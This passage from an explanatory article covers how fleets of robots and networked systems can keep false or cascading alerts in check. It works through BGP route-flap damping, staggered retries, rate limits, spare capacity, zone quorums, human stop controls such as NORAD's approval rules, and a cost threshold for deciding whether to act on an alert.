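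For robots, the rule would reduce the effect of a neighbour that keeps raising false alerts. It could also slow their reaction to a second real hazard soon after the first, unless they track recent alerts separately for each source or type.

### When damping prolongs an outage

Internet engineers tried a similar remedy and found that it could penalize reliable connections. The internet's networks use the Border Gateway Protocol (BGP) to tell one another which addresses they can reach and by what route. In the 1990s, some routes kept failing and returning, and every change made routers across the internet recalculate. Engineers introduced route-flap damping, in which a router temporarily ignores a route that changes too often. One goal was to avoid slowing the recovery of generally well-behaved routes (Villamizar, 1998, *BGP Route Flap Damping*).

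*Route Flap Damping Exacerbates Internet Routing Convergence* (Mao, Govindan and colleagues, 2002) explains the method. A router keeps a penalty score for each route from each neighbour. On Cisco's default settings, a withdrawal adds 1,000 and a change in the route's details adds 500. The score halves every 15 minutes. The router stops using the route when the score passes 2,000 and starts using it again only when the score falls below 750.

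Suppose a route fails three times, two minutes apart. The score is 1,000 after the first failure, 1,912 after the second and 2,743 after the third, so the router suppresses the route. The time until it drops to 750 is:

15 × log₂(2,743 / 750) ≈ 28 minutes

The gap between the two thresholds keeps a route from switching rapidly in and out of use. With a single threshold of 2,000, the route would return after about seven minutes with its score just below the limit, and the next failure would immediately suppress it again.

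One failure can produce many messages. Mao and colleagues give an example with five fully linked routers, of which only router 1 connects directly to the destination. When router 1 withdraws its route, the others still have backup routes through one another, but these all depend on router 1 too. They try these in turn and announce each new choice before finding that it doesn't work. A sixth router, attached only to router 5, receives three changed routes and then a withdrawal. The score it keeps for the route reaches almost 2,500 (3 × 500 + 1,000). If router 1 now restores the connection, the sixth router ignores the restored route for at least 15 minutes, although the original route failed only once.

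This is another form of double counting, because the router treats four messages about one failure as four signs of an unstable route. Larger groups of fully linked routers have more backup routes to try, so the score rises further. In simulations by Mao and colleagues, one failure and recovery could leave an attached router without a route for up to an hour after the connection returned. With damping switched off, the router regained a route in less than 30 seconds.

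Mao and colleagues also reproduced the effect with real Cisco and Juniper routers in a test network. A network operator's 2002 message, *Route Flap Damping*, reports severe cases that July. The evidence that damping helped was weaker. Operators widely credited it with stabilising the internet, but Mao and colleagues knew of no rigorous study that had measured its effect.

Their solution was to ignore a series of steadily worse routes, which usually means that routers are searching for a new path after a failure. This removed the problem in every network layout they tried. Many operators simply turned damping off. Smith (2014) notes in *RFC7196* that RIPE, the European network operators' forum, at one point advised this.

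Later guidance kept the method but changed its settings. *Making Route Flap Damping Usable* (Pelsser, Bush and colleagues, 2014) found that damping severely penalised sites for being well connected, and recommended adjusting a few constants and limits. Cisco's and Juniper's default thresholds were then still the same as in 2002. If an engineer raises the suppression threshold from 2,000 to 6,000, the single failure that scored 2,500 no longer cuts anyone off. But a route that fails every two minutes must then fail nine times instead of three before the router suppresses it, so neighbouring routers handle more of its changes.

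### Spreading out the response

When a true alert makes every agent act at once, spreading out their responses may be enough to prevent a group failure. Suppose fifty robots lose contact with a map server that can answer ten requests a second. If they all try again exactly one second later, some will wait five seconds for an answer. If each gives up after two seconds, thirty of them will fail and try again together. If each robot instead retries at a random moment in the next ten seconds, the server receives an average of five requests a second, and more than ten in any given second only about 1% of the time. The average robot waits five seconds longer before it tries, a delay that is acceptable when fetching a map but not when braking.

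A rate limit caps how often an agent can send messages. BGP routers normally wait 30 seconds before announcing another change to the same route, then send only the latest version. When Mao and colleagues cut the wait to five seconds with damping switched on, recovery took longer because routers announced more of their failed attempts and collected more penalties. The standard recommends applying the limit to new routes but not to withdrawals, so that news of a failure is not delayed. A fleet could likewise limit repeated alerts and status reports but never the first report of a hazard.

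Reserve capacity lets a group absorb the responses that remain. If ten units share a load of 850 and each can carry 100, the group collapses when two disconnect. A group of twelve can lose three and still carry the load. If each unit develops a fault on 1% of days, the two extra units reduce the daily chance of collapse from 0.43% to about 0.0005%, but they require 20% more equipment. They don't help if a false alert tells all twelve to disconnect.

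### Cutting a group off

Dividing the warehouse into ten zones confines a false alert to five robots, but it also keeps a true alert from reaching the other forty-five. Engineers can recover some of the lost protection by combining zones with a quorum. For example, one robot's report could stop its own zone, and reports from two different zones could stop the whole fleet.

| Rule | Days on which the whole fleet stops needlessly | Average needless robot-stops a day |
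|---|---|---|
| Any report stops the fleet | 39.5% | 20 |
| One report stops its zone, two zones stop the fleet | 8.3% | 5.7 |
| Each report stops only its own zone | Almost never | 2.5 |

The middle rule still protects nearby robots immediately, and it can stop the other robots if a hazard such as a fire spreads to another zone.

After the 1979 warning, NORAD spent $16 million, according to GAO, on a test site where staff could run attack scenarios without any connection to the live system. This blocked the route that the test data had taken, but it would not have prevented the chip failure seven months later.

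When the other barriers fail, a human can stop all messages as a last resort. Amazon's engineers did this to end the S3 outage, after trying less drastic remedies for nearly two hours. The control has to work through a separate channel. Otherwise, operators may be able to reach the machines only through the failed network, as happened on the ARPANET. Stopping all messages also blocks true alerts, so agents need a safe way to operate without them, such as driving slowly and relying on their own scanners.

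NORAD went further after June 1980 and required its commander to approve every outgoing warning. Approval can stop a false alert before it spreads, whereas a stop switch only limits the damage afterwards. But approval also delays every true alert, and a surge of requests can overwhelm the people approving them, as happened to Waymo's remote staff.

### Matching the measure to the alert

Whether an agent should act on an alert depends on what each possible mistake would cost. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, F the cost of a false response and M the cost of a missed danger. Acting wastes F if the alert is false, so its expected cost is (1 − p)F. Ignoring the alert has an expected cost of pM. It is better to act when:

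p > F / (F + M)

In the earlier example, where 1% of aisles were blocked, one alert raised the probability of a blockage to 15%. Two independent alerts would raise it to 77%, and three to 98%. If missing a blockage is 20 times as bad as a needless stop, the robot should stop when the probability is above 4.8%, so one alert is enough. If the two errors are equally bad, the threshold is 50% and the robot needs two alerts. If a needless stop is ten times as bad as a missed blockage, the threshold is 91% and it needs three.

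An agent may not have time to wait for another report, even when one would be valuable. A robot moving at 2 metres a second towards a person 3 metres away has 1.5 seconds to stop, so it can't wait for a second robot to drive past and report.

| Alert | Cost of a false response | Cost of a missed danger | Time available | Suitable measures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person in an aisle | Low if only nearby robots stop | Very high | Seconds or less | Act on one report, limit it to a zone, confirm before restarting |
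| Spill in an aisle | Low for one robot, high if all take the same detour | Moderate | Minutes | Named source, expiry, staggered detours, spare space |
| Storage server not answering | Low for one server, high if hundreds make new copies | High if the other copy is also lost | Usually minutes | Try again at random intervals, limit copying, keep spare storage |
| Change in a network route | Moderate | Moderate | Seconds to minutes | Integrity checks, rate limits, separate thresholds |
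| Request to shut down the whole fleet for a suspected software fault | High | Moderate | Hours | Quorum of independent sources, human approval |

The formula is little help when both mistakes would be disastrous and there are only minutes to decide, as in the extreme case of a missile warning. Graded responses are then the most useful measure, because agents can take a cheap, reversible step at once and use the time it gains to check the alert. Bomber crews started their engines for this purpose, since they could shut them down again. After the second false warning in June 1980, SAC required a check before even this step under most conditions. Its duty officer had to compare NORAD's warning with data coming directly from the sensors before sending the crews to their aircraft.
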